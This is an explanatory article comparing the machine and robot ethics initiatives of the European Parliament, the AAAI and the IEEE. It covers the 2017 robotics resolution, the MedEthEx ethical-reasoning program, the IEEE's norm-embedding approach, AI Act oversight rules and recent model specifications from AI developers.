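# Machine and robot ethics initiatives of the European Parliament, the AAAI and the IEEE

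## Who are these three bodies, and what can each of them require?

Machine and robot ethics is the branch of applied ethics that deals with how intelligent machines should behave towards people, and what the people who build, sell and use them owe to everyone else. Three organisations have worked on it since the 2000s: the European Parliament, which is a legislature; the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society of AI researchers; and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also publishes technical standards. All three want intelligent machines to serve human beings, but they have very unequal powers to bring this about. The Parliament can help make law for the whole European Union (EU), while the AAAI can expel a member and the IEEE can publish standards that engineers are free to use or not.

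Machine ethics, in the strict sense, is the attempt to build machines that take ethical considerations into account when they act, while robot ethics is the ethics of the people who design, sell and use robots. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking for new legislation, favors robot ethics. It treats Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being, as rules for designers, producers and operators, "since those laws cannot be converted into machine code". The IEEE Global Initiative's *Ethically Aligned Design*, written by volunteers, also includes machine ethics, and says that machines acting as "quasi-autonomous agents" among people should follow the social and moral norms of their community.

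### The European Parliament

EU voters elect the Parliament's 720 members every five years, most recently in June 2024, according to the European Union's *European Parliament* page. The Parliament is the only EU institution they elect directly. It represents roughly 450 million people in 27 countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The European Parliament and U.S. Interests* (2026). Twenty committees do the detailed work on legislation before the full chamber votes.

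Unlike members of most national parliaments, members of the European Parliament cannot introduce bills, with a few exceptions, because the right to propose EU laws belongs almost entirely to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The exceptions that the European Parliament (2026) lists in a fact sheet on its powers do not include AI. They mostly concern institutional matters, namely the Parliament's composition, the election and duties of its members, its committees of inquiry and the EU's Ombudsman.

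Under *Article 225* of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Parliament may ask the Commission to propose legislation on any matter where the Parliament considers that the EU needs to legislate. The request needs a majority of all members, including absent ones, which today means 361 votes. The Commission "is not obliged to act", as the Parliament's press service put it in *Time for Parliament to have a direct right of legislative initiative*, but if it declines, it must tell the Parliament why. A text that makes such a request is called a legislative own-initiative resolution, and the 2017 robotics resolution is one.

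The European Parliament rarely makes these requests. *The European Parliament as legislator* attributes this to the difficulty of assembling an absolute majority and to members' reluctance to weaken the instrument by overusing it. Parliament has also complained that most of its requests since 2011 had drawn no suitable proposal by 2019, and that the Commission generally missed its deadlines. A Framework Agreement between the two institutions sets those deadlines, and the European Parliament (2026) approved a revised version on 11 March 2026. The Commission has three months to reply to a request. It then has a year to make a proposal, or it can include one in the following year's work programme. If it does neither, it must give Parliament detailed reasons. *EU institutions revise 13-year-old pact to deepen collaboration in crises, laws*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the presidents of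 the two institutions have since signed the revision, which takes effect when it is published in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission can still refuse a request. Parliament can respond by trying to dismiss the entire Commission, which requires two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. Its several attempts to do so, over various grievances, have all failed.

Once the Commission makes a proposal, the Parliament in most fields legislates on an equal footing with the Council, where ministers from the national governments sit. Each can amend the text. If they still disagree after two readings, they go into conciliation, and without a deal the proposal fails. The two institutions adopted the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, under this procedure in 2024. An EU regulation of that kind applies directly in every member state and binds both companies and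 public authorities. The only legal effect of a resolution under Article 225 is that the Commission has to answer it.

### The AAAI

The AAAI was founded in 1979 as the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. It is a nonprofit society that runs conferences, publishes proceedings and a magazine, and awards grants. Its goals include the "responsible use" of AI. Anyone who meets the qualifications set by its governing board, the Executive Council, can join by applying and paying dues. Students can join but cannot vote. People can and do build AI systems without being members.

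On 28 January 2019 the AAAI council adopted a code of professional ethics, adapted from that of the Association for Computing Machinery, an older society for computing as a whole. The code is addressed to students, instructors and even "anyone who uses AI technology in an impactful way", but the AAAI can penalize only its members, so it cannot penalize an employer who has not joined. A member who sees a breach should consider reporting it, and the council or a committee may review the report. Possible penalties include suspension and expulsion. Under the AAAI's bylaws, the council must first give the accused written notice with reasons and hold a hearing, and two thirds of the full council must then vote for the penalty. A simple majority can later readmit the person. An expelled member loses the society's privileges and perhaps some reputation, but can still work in AI.

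The society also has little scope to campaign for laws. It is a charity under US tax rules, so its bylaws forbid it to make lobbying for legislation a substantial part of its activities.

### The IEEE and its Standards Association

The IEEE describes itself as the world's largest technical professional organisation. It has over 533,000 members in more than 190 countries, and more than 69 per cent of them live outside the United States. Most members are engineers and scientists in electrical engineering, computing and related fields.

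The IEEE's standards come from a separate arm, the IEEE Standards Association, whose operations manual describes its work as voluntary consensus standardisation. A technical standard sets out requirements or a procedure in enough detail for different people to apply it in the same way. When the association approves a standard, it signals that the IEEE judges the document to be sound engineering and that representatives of the industries, governments or public interests affected have reached a consensus. The IEEE states in a notice printed in its standards that use of a standard "is wholly voluntary".

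A company can put an IEEE standard's number on its product without any check by the IEEE, which is awkward for buyers. Under the manual, unauthorised use of the number counts solely as the company's own declaration of conformance, and the company must make clear that the IEEE has not certified, endorsed or approved the product. The Standards Association may, with the approval of the IEEE's board, set up groups that do test or certify products.

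*Ethically Aligned Design* has even less authority. The IEEE published it in 2019 as the work of a volunteer programme, with a notice that the views in it are those of its authors and "do not necessarily reflect the official policy or position" of the IEEE. Citing it as the IEEE's position on AI ethics therefore overstates its authority.

### From principle to law

The texts that these bodies and others produce fall into six kinds, here in rising order of legal force.

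A principle is a general statement of what ought to hold. Nobody can enforce one, and a company that ignores it risks little more than criticism. Principles have an indirect effect when people draw on them to draft codes, standards or laws.

A code of conduct turns principles into duties for a profession or a group of signatories. The organisation behind it can discipline its own members, as the AAAI can, and may revoke membership for a serious breach. Some codes have no body to enforce them, such as the one for robotics engineers that the Parliament attached to its 2017 resolution and labelled voluntary.

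A voluntary technical standard sets requirements specific enough to build to and test. Its publisher does not enforce it, and an engineer who ignores it breaks no rule. But others can make it binding. For example, if a hospital writes the standard into its contract for a robot, a supplier who departs from it is in breach and the hospital can sue.

Certification adds an assessor, who examines a product or an organisation against a standard or a set of criteria and reports the finding in writing. The certifier can refuse or withdraw the certificate. How much that matters depends on whether customers or regulators ask for one.

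A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a recognised European standards body writes at the Commission's request and that the Commission then references in the Official Journal. Following it is voluntary, but the authorities presume that a company that does so has met the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. A company that doesn't follow it has to prove its compliance another way. None of the three bodies, the Parliament, the AAAI or the IEEE, can issue a harmonised standard alone.

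Law is the only kind of text here that binds people who never agreed to it. Public authorities and courts enforce it, and under the AI Act they can impose fines and order a system off the market.

Practical influence does not always follow this order. A supplier may act sooner to satisfy a large customer that insists on an IEEE standard than to comply with a law whose deadline is two years away.

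The difference is clearest in the demand that a person must always be able to stop the machine. Three of the wordings below come from real texts, and the other three are illustrations with invented figures.

| Kind of text | How the demand reads | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Humans must have control over intelligent machines "at all times". | European Parliament, 2017 resolution |
| Code of conduct | "You should integrate obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", consistent with reasonable design objectives. | European Parliament, model licence for designers in the annex to the same resolution |
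| Voluntary technical standard | From every operating mode, the machine shall reach a safe state within 0.5 seconds of the operator pressing the stop control. The tester shall run 20 trials in each mode. | Illustration |
| Certification | An independent assessor tested this model, with software version 2.1, and found that it meets the stopping requirement. The certificate lapses if the maker changes the control software. | Illustration |
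| Harmonised standard | The same stopping requirement and test, plus an annex that matches them to the relevant article of the AI Act. | Illustration |
| Law | The people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", so that it halts in a safe state. | AI Act, *Article 14* |

The AAAI's code has no close equivalent in this table. Its nearest duty applies earlier in a system's life. Under that duty, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, AI professionals should either reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use or not deploy it.

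The demand narrowed as it became law. The Parliament's 2017 principle covered every intelligent machine. The duty in the AI Act covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk because of their use or the product they are part of, and the European Commission's *Article 14* summary adds that oversight should be proportional to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The legal wording also omits most of what an engineer needs to know, such as how quickly the machine must halt or how many trials count as a test. Technical standards are meant to answer such questions.

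The stop button is not yet enforceable under the AI Act either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the harmonised standards were not ready. The law firm COBALT gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices, machinery and lifts.

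### Main documents by date

**European Parliament**
- 16 February 2017: resolution on *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*
- 20 October 2020: resolution on a framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies
- 13 June 2024: AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, with the Council
- 8 July 2026: Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, with the Council

**AAAI**
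- 2009: report of the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures
- 28 January 2019: Code of Professional Ethics and Conduct
- 2025: report of the Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research

**IEEE**
- 2016 and 2017: public drafts of *Ethically Aligned Design*
- 2019: *Ethically Aligned Design*, First Edition
- 2021: IEEE 7000, the standard that gives the IEEE 7000 series its name

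## Should ethics be built into the machine or demanded of its makers?

Machine ethics is the attempt to build moral principles into a machine, while robot ethics places the duties on the people who design, sell and operate it. Researchers at a 2005 AAAI symposium pursued machine ethics. The European Parliament chose robot ethics in 2017, though part of its Charter on Robotics supports machine ethics, and the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* calls for both. The two are compatible, since a company can build ethical rules into a robot and still answer for what the robot does. The harder questions are how much moral judgement anyone can build into a machine and who should decide what that judgement contains.

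### The 2005 symposium

The AAAI held its Fall Symposium on Machine Ethics on 4–6 November 2005 in Arlington, Virginia. The computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson chaired it. The papers AAAI lists include one on a mobile robot based on utilitarianism, one on formal logics of obligation, one on Asimov's laws and one "critical view". Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed a program that would search the web for people's opinions of an action and its usual consequences, and follow the majority.

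After the organisers rejected his paper, Bill Hibbard complained in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* that almost every paper on implementation relied on logic. He thought the symposium should at least have covered reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. His complaint looks stronger now that AI developers use reinforcement learning to shape how their models behave.

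The AAAI hosted this work without adopting it as policy. The society's own code of 2019 is addressed to people.

Two of the chairs, Anderson and Anderson (2007), made the case for the field in the society's magazine. Their article, *Machine Ethics*, argued that machines should represent ethical principles explicitly. It used the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An implicit agent behaves acceptably because its designer has constrained it, like a lawnmower that stops when someone lifts it. An explicit agent holds principles in a form it can calculate with and uses them to choose an action. The Andersons preferred explicit agents because they can justify a choice by citing a principle and can apply principles in situations their designers did not foresee.

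Many philosophers object that a machine cannot be a moral agent, since it has no consciousness or free will. The Andersons replied that holding someone morally responsible requires intention and some kind of free will, but doing the right thing and citing an acceptable reason for it does not. If they are right, machine ethics leaves responsibility with human beings, and manufacturers cannot use it as an excuse.

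### MedEthEx: when should a doctor challenge a refusal?

The Andersons and Armen began with Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, a moral theory that already resembles arithmetic. For each action, the user of their program JEREMY estimates how much pleasure or displeasure it would bring each person, on a scale from +2 to −2, and how likely that is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). An action that would very likely delight one person and has a middling chance of mildly annoying another scores 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.1. JEREMY recommends the action with the highest score. The team moved on from utilitarianism because this kind of theory can justify killing one person to save five.

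They turned to W. D. Ross, a philosopher who held that people have several duties and that a stronger duty can override any of them. Ross offered only intuition for settling conflicts between duties. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, set out to learn a method from examples. Their program, MedEthEx, advises on a single medical dilemma. When a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended, the health worker must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

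MedEthEx scores both options on three duties taken from a standard text on biomedical ethics:

- **Nonmaleficence** (avoiding harm) runs from −2, where the option will probably lead to severe harm that was preventable, to +2, where it will probably prevent severe harm.
- **Beneficence** (doing good) runs from −2 to +2 in the same way, according to the patient's quality of life.
- **Respect for autonomy** is −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a refusal that seems less than fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting one that seems fully autonomous. A fully autonomous decision rests on sufficient understanding and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

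The team trained the program on four cases. They took the right answers from the published views of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from their own ethicist. The scores below are in the order harm, benefit, autonomy.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Experts' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
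| 2. A medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours that it is unsafe | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| 3. Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| 4. Safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, apparently because he is depressed | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

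The program works with the difference between the two options. In case 1, accepting leads trying again by −4 on harm, −4 on benefit and +3 on autonomy. Each case also supplies a counterexample, which the team made by swapping the two options. A technique called inductive logic programming then searches for general rules that fit all the examples and none of the counterexamples. It found four. One option is preferable to the other if its lead reaches every threshold in at least one row:

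| Rule | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | any | −2 |
| 4 | any | 3 | −2 |

In words, the health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would lead to any preventable harm or to a severe loss of benefit. Otherwise, the worker should accept the refusal.

If the patient in case 1 refuses the antibiotic because of a false rumour rather than on religious grounds, accepting his refusal scores only +1 on autonomy. The lead of trying again changes from +4, +4, −3, which satisfies none of the rules, to +4, +4, −2, which satisfies the third. This one-point difference in autonomy changes the advice from accepting the refusal to trying again.

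This dilemma has 18 possible cases, which combine three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy. The rules recommend accepting the refusal in 11 cases and trying again in the other seven. The team had given the program only four cases, and reported that its answers to the other 14 matched the consensus of ethicists.

A simpler method that gave each duty a fixed weight would have failed. Anderson and colleagues note that fixed weights cannot express how the duties relate, and the training cases prove it. If *h*, *b* and *a* are the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy, getting case 1 right requires 3*a* to be greater than 4*h* + 4*b*, while getting case 3 right requires *h* + *b* to be greater than *a*, and no set of positive weights meets both conditions.

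### Why it did not generalise easily

MedEthEx covers one dilemma with two options, and a small table could hold all of its answers. Someone also has to make the most difficult judgement before the program starts, by deciding whether the patient's refusal is fully autonomous. That judgement alone can change the advice. MedEthEx asks the user relevant questions to help with this, but it cannot observe the patient.

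Building ethics into a machine also depends on agreement among experts. Anderson and colleagues say that their system can learn a principle only as far as ethicists agree about particular cases. They chose medicine partly because ethicists agree more there than in other fields. Even so, they left out justice, the fourth duty in their source text, and planned to find out later how much consensus there was about it. Law or journalism would need its own list of duties and agreed cases.

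Some of the learned rules also go beyond the evidence. The second rule covers combinations of scores that are worse than those in the case it came from, because no counterexample ruled this out. The team called this "somewhat speculative" and proposed to correct the rule if a counterexample turned up. This approach is reasonable for an adviser whose user can ignore it, but riskier for a machine that acts alone.

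The Andersons carried the principle over to a second machine, EthEl, a prototype for the care of older people. EthEl decides when to remind a patient to take a medicine and when to report a refusal to an overseer, such as a doctor. The overseer enters the greatest harm that could follow from a missed dose and the number of hours before it would occur. As those hours pass, the scores change until reminding the patient becomes preferable to not reminding, and later notifying the overseer becomes preferable to not notifying. This extended the principle from advising to acting, but the new problem was close to the old one and used the same three duties. A later medical adviser, *METHAD*, starts from the same biomedical principles but uses a different learning method, which represents medical details as nodes in a network of causes.

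The Andersons answered the charge of narrowness by arguing that nobody can program more ethics than ethicists have worked out, and that an advisory machine can hand disputed cases back to a person. Handing cases back works in a consulting room, where there is time to ask, but not in a driverless car with half a second to brake.

### The Parliament's answer: address the makers

Asimov's laws are ranked by priority. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. A further law, placed above these three, forbids harm to humanity as a whole. In its 2017 resolution, the European Parliament applied the laws to the makers and operators of robots rather than to the robots themselves, arguing that the laws "cannot be converted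 into machine code".

The resolution gives no argument for its claim that Asimov's laws can't be turned into code, but one is easy to supply. A program that obeyed the first law would need a test for harm that gave sensible results for a surgeon's incision, a bad investment tip and an insult. It would also have to predict what would happen if it did nothing. MedEthEx could apply a duty not to harm only because a person had already judged how severe the harm was. So the Parliament was right about the laws as Asimov wrote them, at least for the programming methods of the time. But the Andersons and Armen did code an ethical rule for one dilemma, so the claim doesn't hold for all ethical rules.

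The Parliament's own Charter on Robotics, the set of codes and model licences annexed to the resolution, fits this view badly. It calls for a framework that makes it possible to judge behaviour case by case and "to take decisions in accordance with a pre-set hierarchy of values". It does not specify who takes the decisions, and there is no conflict if engineers and ethics committees do. But two paragraphs later the Charter asks for a procedure for resolving ethical dilemmas that would allow "these systems to function in an ethically responsible manner". The phrasing is very close to a definition by Anderson and Anderson in *Machine Ethics*, a 2011 book with the same title as their article. The definition refers to machines that function "in an ethically responsible manner through their own ethical decision making". The Charter leaves out the last six words, and elsewhere it says the drafters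 of its code should treat "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents".

The Parliament most likely wanted robots to behave ethically by design and people to answer for the results. That position is coherent, but it requires somebody to put the hierarchy of values into the machine, which the remark about machine code seemed to rule out.

A strict hierarchy would also work poorly. The Charter lists the same four principles as the biomedical text behind MedEthEx, without ranking them. MedEthEx uses three of the four. If autonomy always took priority, the doctor would have to accept every refusal, including that of the man who denies he has cancer. If either of the other two always took priority, the doctor would have to keep pressing the man who refuses antibiotics on religious grounds. No ranking of the three gives the experts' answer in all four training cases.

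Critics of the Parliament's approach can point out that makers cannot foresee every situation their robots will meet. The Parliament concedes in the same resolution that robots able to learn involve "a certain degree of unpredictability in their behaviour". A duty on the designer does not settle what the robot should do when it has to choose.

Those who would demand ethics of the makers can argue that people respond to blame and liability, while robots don't. In *Ethics for Machines*, J. Storrs Hall made the related argument that with the AI programs of his day, the moral agent was the programmer, who had done the intelligent part of the work. That reasoning is weaker for systems that learn their skills from data, although a company still chooses to train and release them.

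The reply settles who is responsible, but not what the machine should do. If the law requires a care robot to respect both the dignity and the health of its users, for example, its designer still has to decide what the robot does when a resident refuses a pill, and will write that decision into the machine in some form.

### The IEEE's middle course

In the "Embedding Values" chapter of *Ethically Aligned Design*, the IEEE Global Initiative doubts that engineers can build structures into a machine that correspond directly to values such as fairness or security, because the concept of a value is hard to define. It proposes working with norms instead, which are what a particular community expects in a particular situation. Researchers can observe norms in people's behaviour, and engineers can write them as instructions. For example, "Do not stand too close to people" becomes a minimum distance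 that the robot can measure.

The method has three steps, which a robot that delivers medicines in a nursing home can illustrate.

The developers first identify the community's norms through empirical research. They might find that staff knock and wait before entering a resident's room. They have to include vulnerable and under-represented groups, so that the findings don't just reflect the views of whoever dominates the home. They should also ask what people expect of a robot, since some norms for human workers, such as taking regular breaks, don't apply to it. Norms conflict, so the developers also need to know how people settle conflicts. For example, most staff would presumably go straight in if they heard a resident fall.

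The chapter describes three ways the developers can then implement the norms. They can write the knocking rule and its exception explicitly, which makes the robot's reasoning easy to inspect but leaves the robot unable to adapt. They can let the robot learn from examples of acceptable behaviour, at the risk that it learns something nobody intended. Or they can combine the two, with a learning system that proposes actions and a rule-based "gateway" that blocks the unacceptable ones. The Initiative strongly encourages a fail-safe of this last kind. The fail-safe should enforce a few norms that the robot must never break and should not adjust its own settings while running. If it detects a violation, it should disable the robot safely or limit what the robot can do until someone finds the cause.

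The third step is evaluation, which begins before full deployment and continues while the robot is in use. A mathematical proof can cover everything the robot is allowed to do, but the assessor needs access to the robot's decision-making. Testing in sample scenarios is easier but supports less confidence. The Initiative wants assessors to state how strong their method was. It treats some failures as unavoidable and asks organisations to record them in a public database. Because norms change, the developers must also keep updating the robot and consult users and the community when they do.

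In 2021, two years after the First Edition, the IEEE published IEEE 7007, a standard that supports this work. It is an ontology, a formal set of concepts with definitions and logical relations that both people and software can use. It covers norms and ethical principles, privacy, transparency, accountability, and the handling of ethical violations by robots and automated systems. In the nursing home, it could help the manufacturer, the software supplier and the assessor mean the same thing by "norm", "violation" and "responsible agent" when they read the robot's log. The standard doesn't specify whether the robot should knock. It helps with the second and third steps, where vague terms would make a design hard to check.

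The main objection to the IEEE's method is that it copies what people do, which may be wrong. A community can have racist or sexist norms, and a robot that learned them faithfully would pass a test of whether it conforms to that community. To prevent this, the Initiative requires the norms that developers implement to respect universal human rights. It also expects a robot to refuse if its owner asks it to use derogatory language about a social group.

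This reply is sound in clear cases, but it reintroduces the problem that observation was supposed to avoid. Somebody has to decide when a local custom violates a human right, and no survey of the community can settle that. The Initiative acknowledges that such tensions may need new democratic processes, which it does not describe in detail. The method also assumes that developers can say which community a system will serve. They can for a nursing home robot, but a chatbot with users in every country has no single community whose norms its developers could study.

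### Written values for today's models

Developers of large AI models now write down, in ordinary language, how they want a model to behave, and train it accordingly. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior".

OpenAI published a major revision of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address, a reason that closely resembles the Andersons' case for explicit principles. The new text's five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The first is the foundation, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI sets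 the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. An updated "chain of command" determines which instructions prevail when they conflict. OpenAI also added a principle that the model should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop it, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026).

This weakens the Parliament's stated reason for addressing only the makers. OpenAI does not have to turn "harm" into machine code, because its models have learned from human writing how people use the word. The Parliament's conclusion still holds, because the company that writes the values and trains the model can be held responsible for the result.

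Writing a value down does not ensure that a model follows it. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its models do not yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec and that it is exploring new training methods. To learn how a model behaves, an assessor therefore has to test it as well as read the document.

The choice of examples also matters. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the new version similar to the old one, which he considers solid, but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach neither the model nor the reader what to do in hard cases. MedEthEx shows why this is a serious complaint, since the program could learn which duty should yield only from training cases in which duties conflicted.

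In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz compared an earlier version of the Model Spec with Asimov's laws. He thought it helped to tell a model to do what people mean rather than what they literally say, but he doubted that this ultimately escapes the problems in Asimov's stories.

The developers' approach also differs from the IEEE's in who chooses the content. The IEEE Global Initiative wants researchers to find out what a community expects and to involve its members in judging the result. OpenAI writes the Model Spec itself, though it tells its models to follow relevant social norms. The model then has to work out during a conversation much of what the IEEE's method would have developers establish beforehand.

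In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which THE Journal described that month in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft is closer to a pre-set hierarchy of values, since it puts human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. A strict ranking is easier to defend here than in the medical cases, because it settles who has the final say without deciding how to weigh a patient's health against his wishes. There is no evidence yet of how well the code works. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it was published, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

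## What did the European Parliament propose for robots in 2017?

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on civil law rules for robots, which would have required every member state to adopt common rules in its national law. These rules would mostly have covered who is liable when a robot injures someone or damages something. The Parliament also wanted a register of advanced robots and compulsory insurance for them. It asked the Commission to consider creating an EU agency for robotics and, in the long run, a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated machines. An annex contained the Charter on Robotics, with a code for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users.

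### From the draft to the vote

The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robotics in 2015, according to *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, a study the committee commissioned from the law scholar Nathalie Nevejans (2016). The rapporteur, the member who drafts a text and steers it through Parliament, was Mady Delvaux, a social democrat from Luxembourg. In June 2016 the Parliament's foresight unit published an expert study on the ethics of cyber-physical systems, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) describes as robots and networked computers that interact with the physical world, such as automated cars, drones and healthcare robots. The unit also helped draft the Charter. The committee approved Delvaux's report in January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial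 intelligence* (2017).

Sources give two different counts of the final vote. The Parliament's press release, reprinted in EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence*, and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* (2017) both give 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The European Parliament's legislative database gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. The official minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), list 28 roll-call votes on the report that day, the last on the resolution as a whole. The database figures may come from a different vote, but that is a guess. Both counts exceed the 376 votes, a majority of the 751 seats at the time, that a request to the Commission needed.

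The European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), Delvaux's first version of the text, was bolder than the 2017 version on almost every contested point.

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Adopted text, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | Strict liability "as a rule" | The Commission should evaluate whether strict liability or a "risk management approach" is better |
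| Effect of a robot's autonomy | The more autonomous the robot, the lower other parties' responsibility | The more autonomous the robot, the greater its trainer's responsibility |
| Electronic persons | "with specific rights and obligations" | Only "in the long run", and with no mention of rights |
| EU agency | The Parliament calls for its creation | The Commission should consider it |
| Jobs | Member states should seriously consider a basic income, and companies should disclose how many smart robots they use | The Commission should monitor job trends |

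The reversal on autonomy probably matters most, because under the draft a company could have reduced its responsibility by making its robot more independent. The adopted text removes that incentive and adds that, for the time being, a person, not the robot, must bear the responsibility.

Delvaux objected more to the cuts to the text on employment. The committee's version, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), included a passage on taxing robots' work to pay for retraining, which the plenary also dropped. After the vote, EU Reporter quoted her complaint that a coalition of the right had "refused to take account of possible negative consequences on the job market".

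### Which machines did it cover?

The European Parliament asked for a common EU definition of a smart autonomous robot, based on five characteristics. Such a robot gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its surroundings, has at least a minor physical body, adapts its behaviour to its environment, and is not alive. The fifth characteristic, learning from experience, is optional. A chatbot would not meet this definition because it has no body, although some parts of the resolution, such as the demand for explanations of automated decisions, apply to AI in general.

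Nevejans pointed out that the definition also excludes most surgical robots and drones, although the resolution has passages on both. These machines are not autonomous, since a surgeon or a pilot on the ground controls them remotely. She also expected that if smart robots had their own liability rules, the two sides in a lawsuit would argue over whether the robot was smart enough for those rules to apply, and would need an expert to settle the point before the case could begin. She suggested applying the same new rules to all robots.

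### The code for robotics engineers

The first part of the Charter is a voluntary code of conduct for everyone who researches or designs robots. A voluntary code suited members such as Michał Boni, who told the debate on 15 February, on behalf of the civil liberties committee, that this was "not the time for strong regulation" (verbatim record, European Parliament, 2017).

The code is based on the same four principles of medical ethics as the text behind MedEthEx. Beneficence and non-maleficence require robots to serve people's best interests and not to harm them. Human autonomy means that people should be able to make an informed and uncoerced decision about the terms on which they deal with robots. Justice means a fair distribution of the benefits of robotics and, in particular, affordable robots for home care and healthcare. An engineer can act on the first three principles but has limited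 influence over justice, because the company sets the price and a health insurer or ministry decides whether to pay it.

The principles conflict when a robot deals with a person who is harming himself. Nevejans gives the example of a robot that stops an alcoholic from drinking, which seems to serve beneficence but violate autonomy. The code does not resolve this conflict, but she proposed a rule that does. The robot should obey the person, but if an order could endanger him or others, it should first give a warning he can understand. It should refuse outright if third parties could be in danger. Under this rule, the robot warns the drinker and then lets him drink. The rule is debatable, but an engineer could implement it, at least for dangers the robot can recognise. The Parliament did not add it to the Charter.

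Under the code's rule on precaution, researchers should anticipate possible effects on safety and take proportionate measures, while still encouraging progress. A later passage sets a rough benchmark that people in a study should not normally face more risk than they do in their everyday lives. The code also urges bodies that fund robotics research to request a risk assessment with every application. This is one of the few provisions in the Charter that gives anyone leverage, because a funder can refuse to fund the research.

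Under the code, engineers should be accountable for the social, environmental and health effects of robotics "on present and future generations". The code doesn't specify to whom they should be accountable, or any penalty. A single engineer can hardly be accountable for what an entire industry does to people not yet born, so this rule is at best a reminder.

The privacy rules are stricter and partly unworkable. Under the code, engineers should keep private information secure, make sure that nobody can identify individuals except in exceptional circumstances and with clear consent, and delete a person's data on request. They should also obtain consent "prior to any man-machine interaction". This is reasonable for a robot that washes a patient, but a delivery robot on a pavement interacts with everyone who steps out of its way and cannot ask each of them for consent first.

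### Reversibility

Reversibility is the idea in the engineers' code that comes closest to a technical specification. The European Parliament describes a "reversibility model" that defines which actions the robot can reverse and how. A user can undo the last action or a series of actions and return to a point where everything was still in order.

Formally, an action *a* takes the world from a state *s* to a new state *a*(*s*). The action is reversible in *s* if the robot has a series of actions *b* that leads back to *s*, so that *b*(*a*(*s*)) = *s*. To undo several actions, the robot has to reverse them from last to first, so it must keep a log of what it has done.

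Suppose a kitchen robot opens a cupboard, puts a clean plate inside and closes the door. The owner wants the plate back on the table and presses "undo" three times. The robot opens the door (the reverse of closing it), takes the plate out and closes the door. If it reversed its actions in their original order, it would first try to close a door that was already shut, then try to take the plate out with the door still closed.

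If the robot pours leftover soup down the drain, it cannot get the soup back. A good reversibility model marks this action as irreversible, and the designer can make the robot ask for permission first. The designer can also make irreversible actions reversible, for instance by having the robot keep the soup in the fridge until evening, much as a computer moves deleted files to a bin.

A robot that reverses an action can't restore everything to its earlier state. It has used some battery power, and somebody may have put a glass where the plate used to stand. The designer has to decide which features of the earlier state matter, and the robot has to check that the reverse action is still safe before carrying it out.

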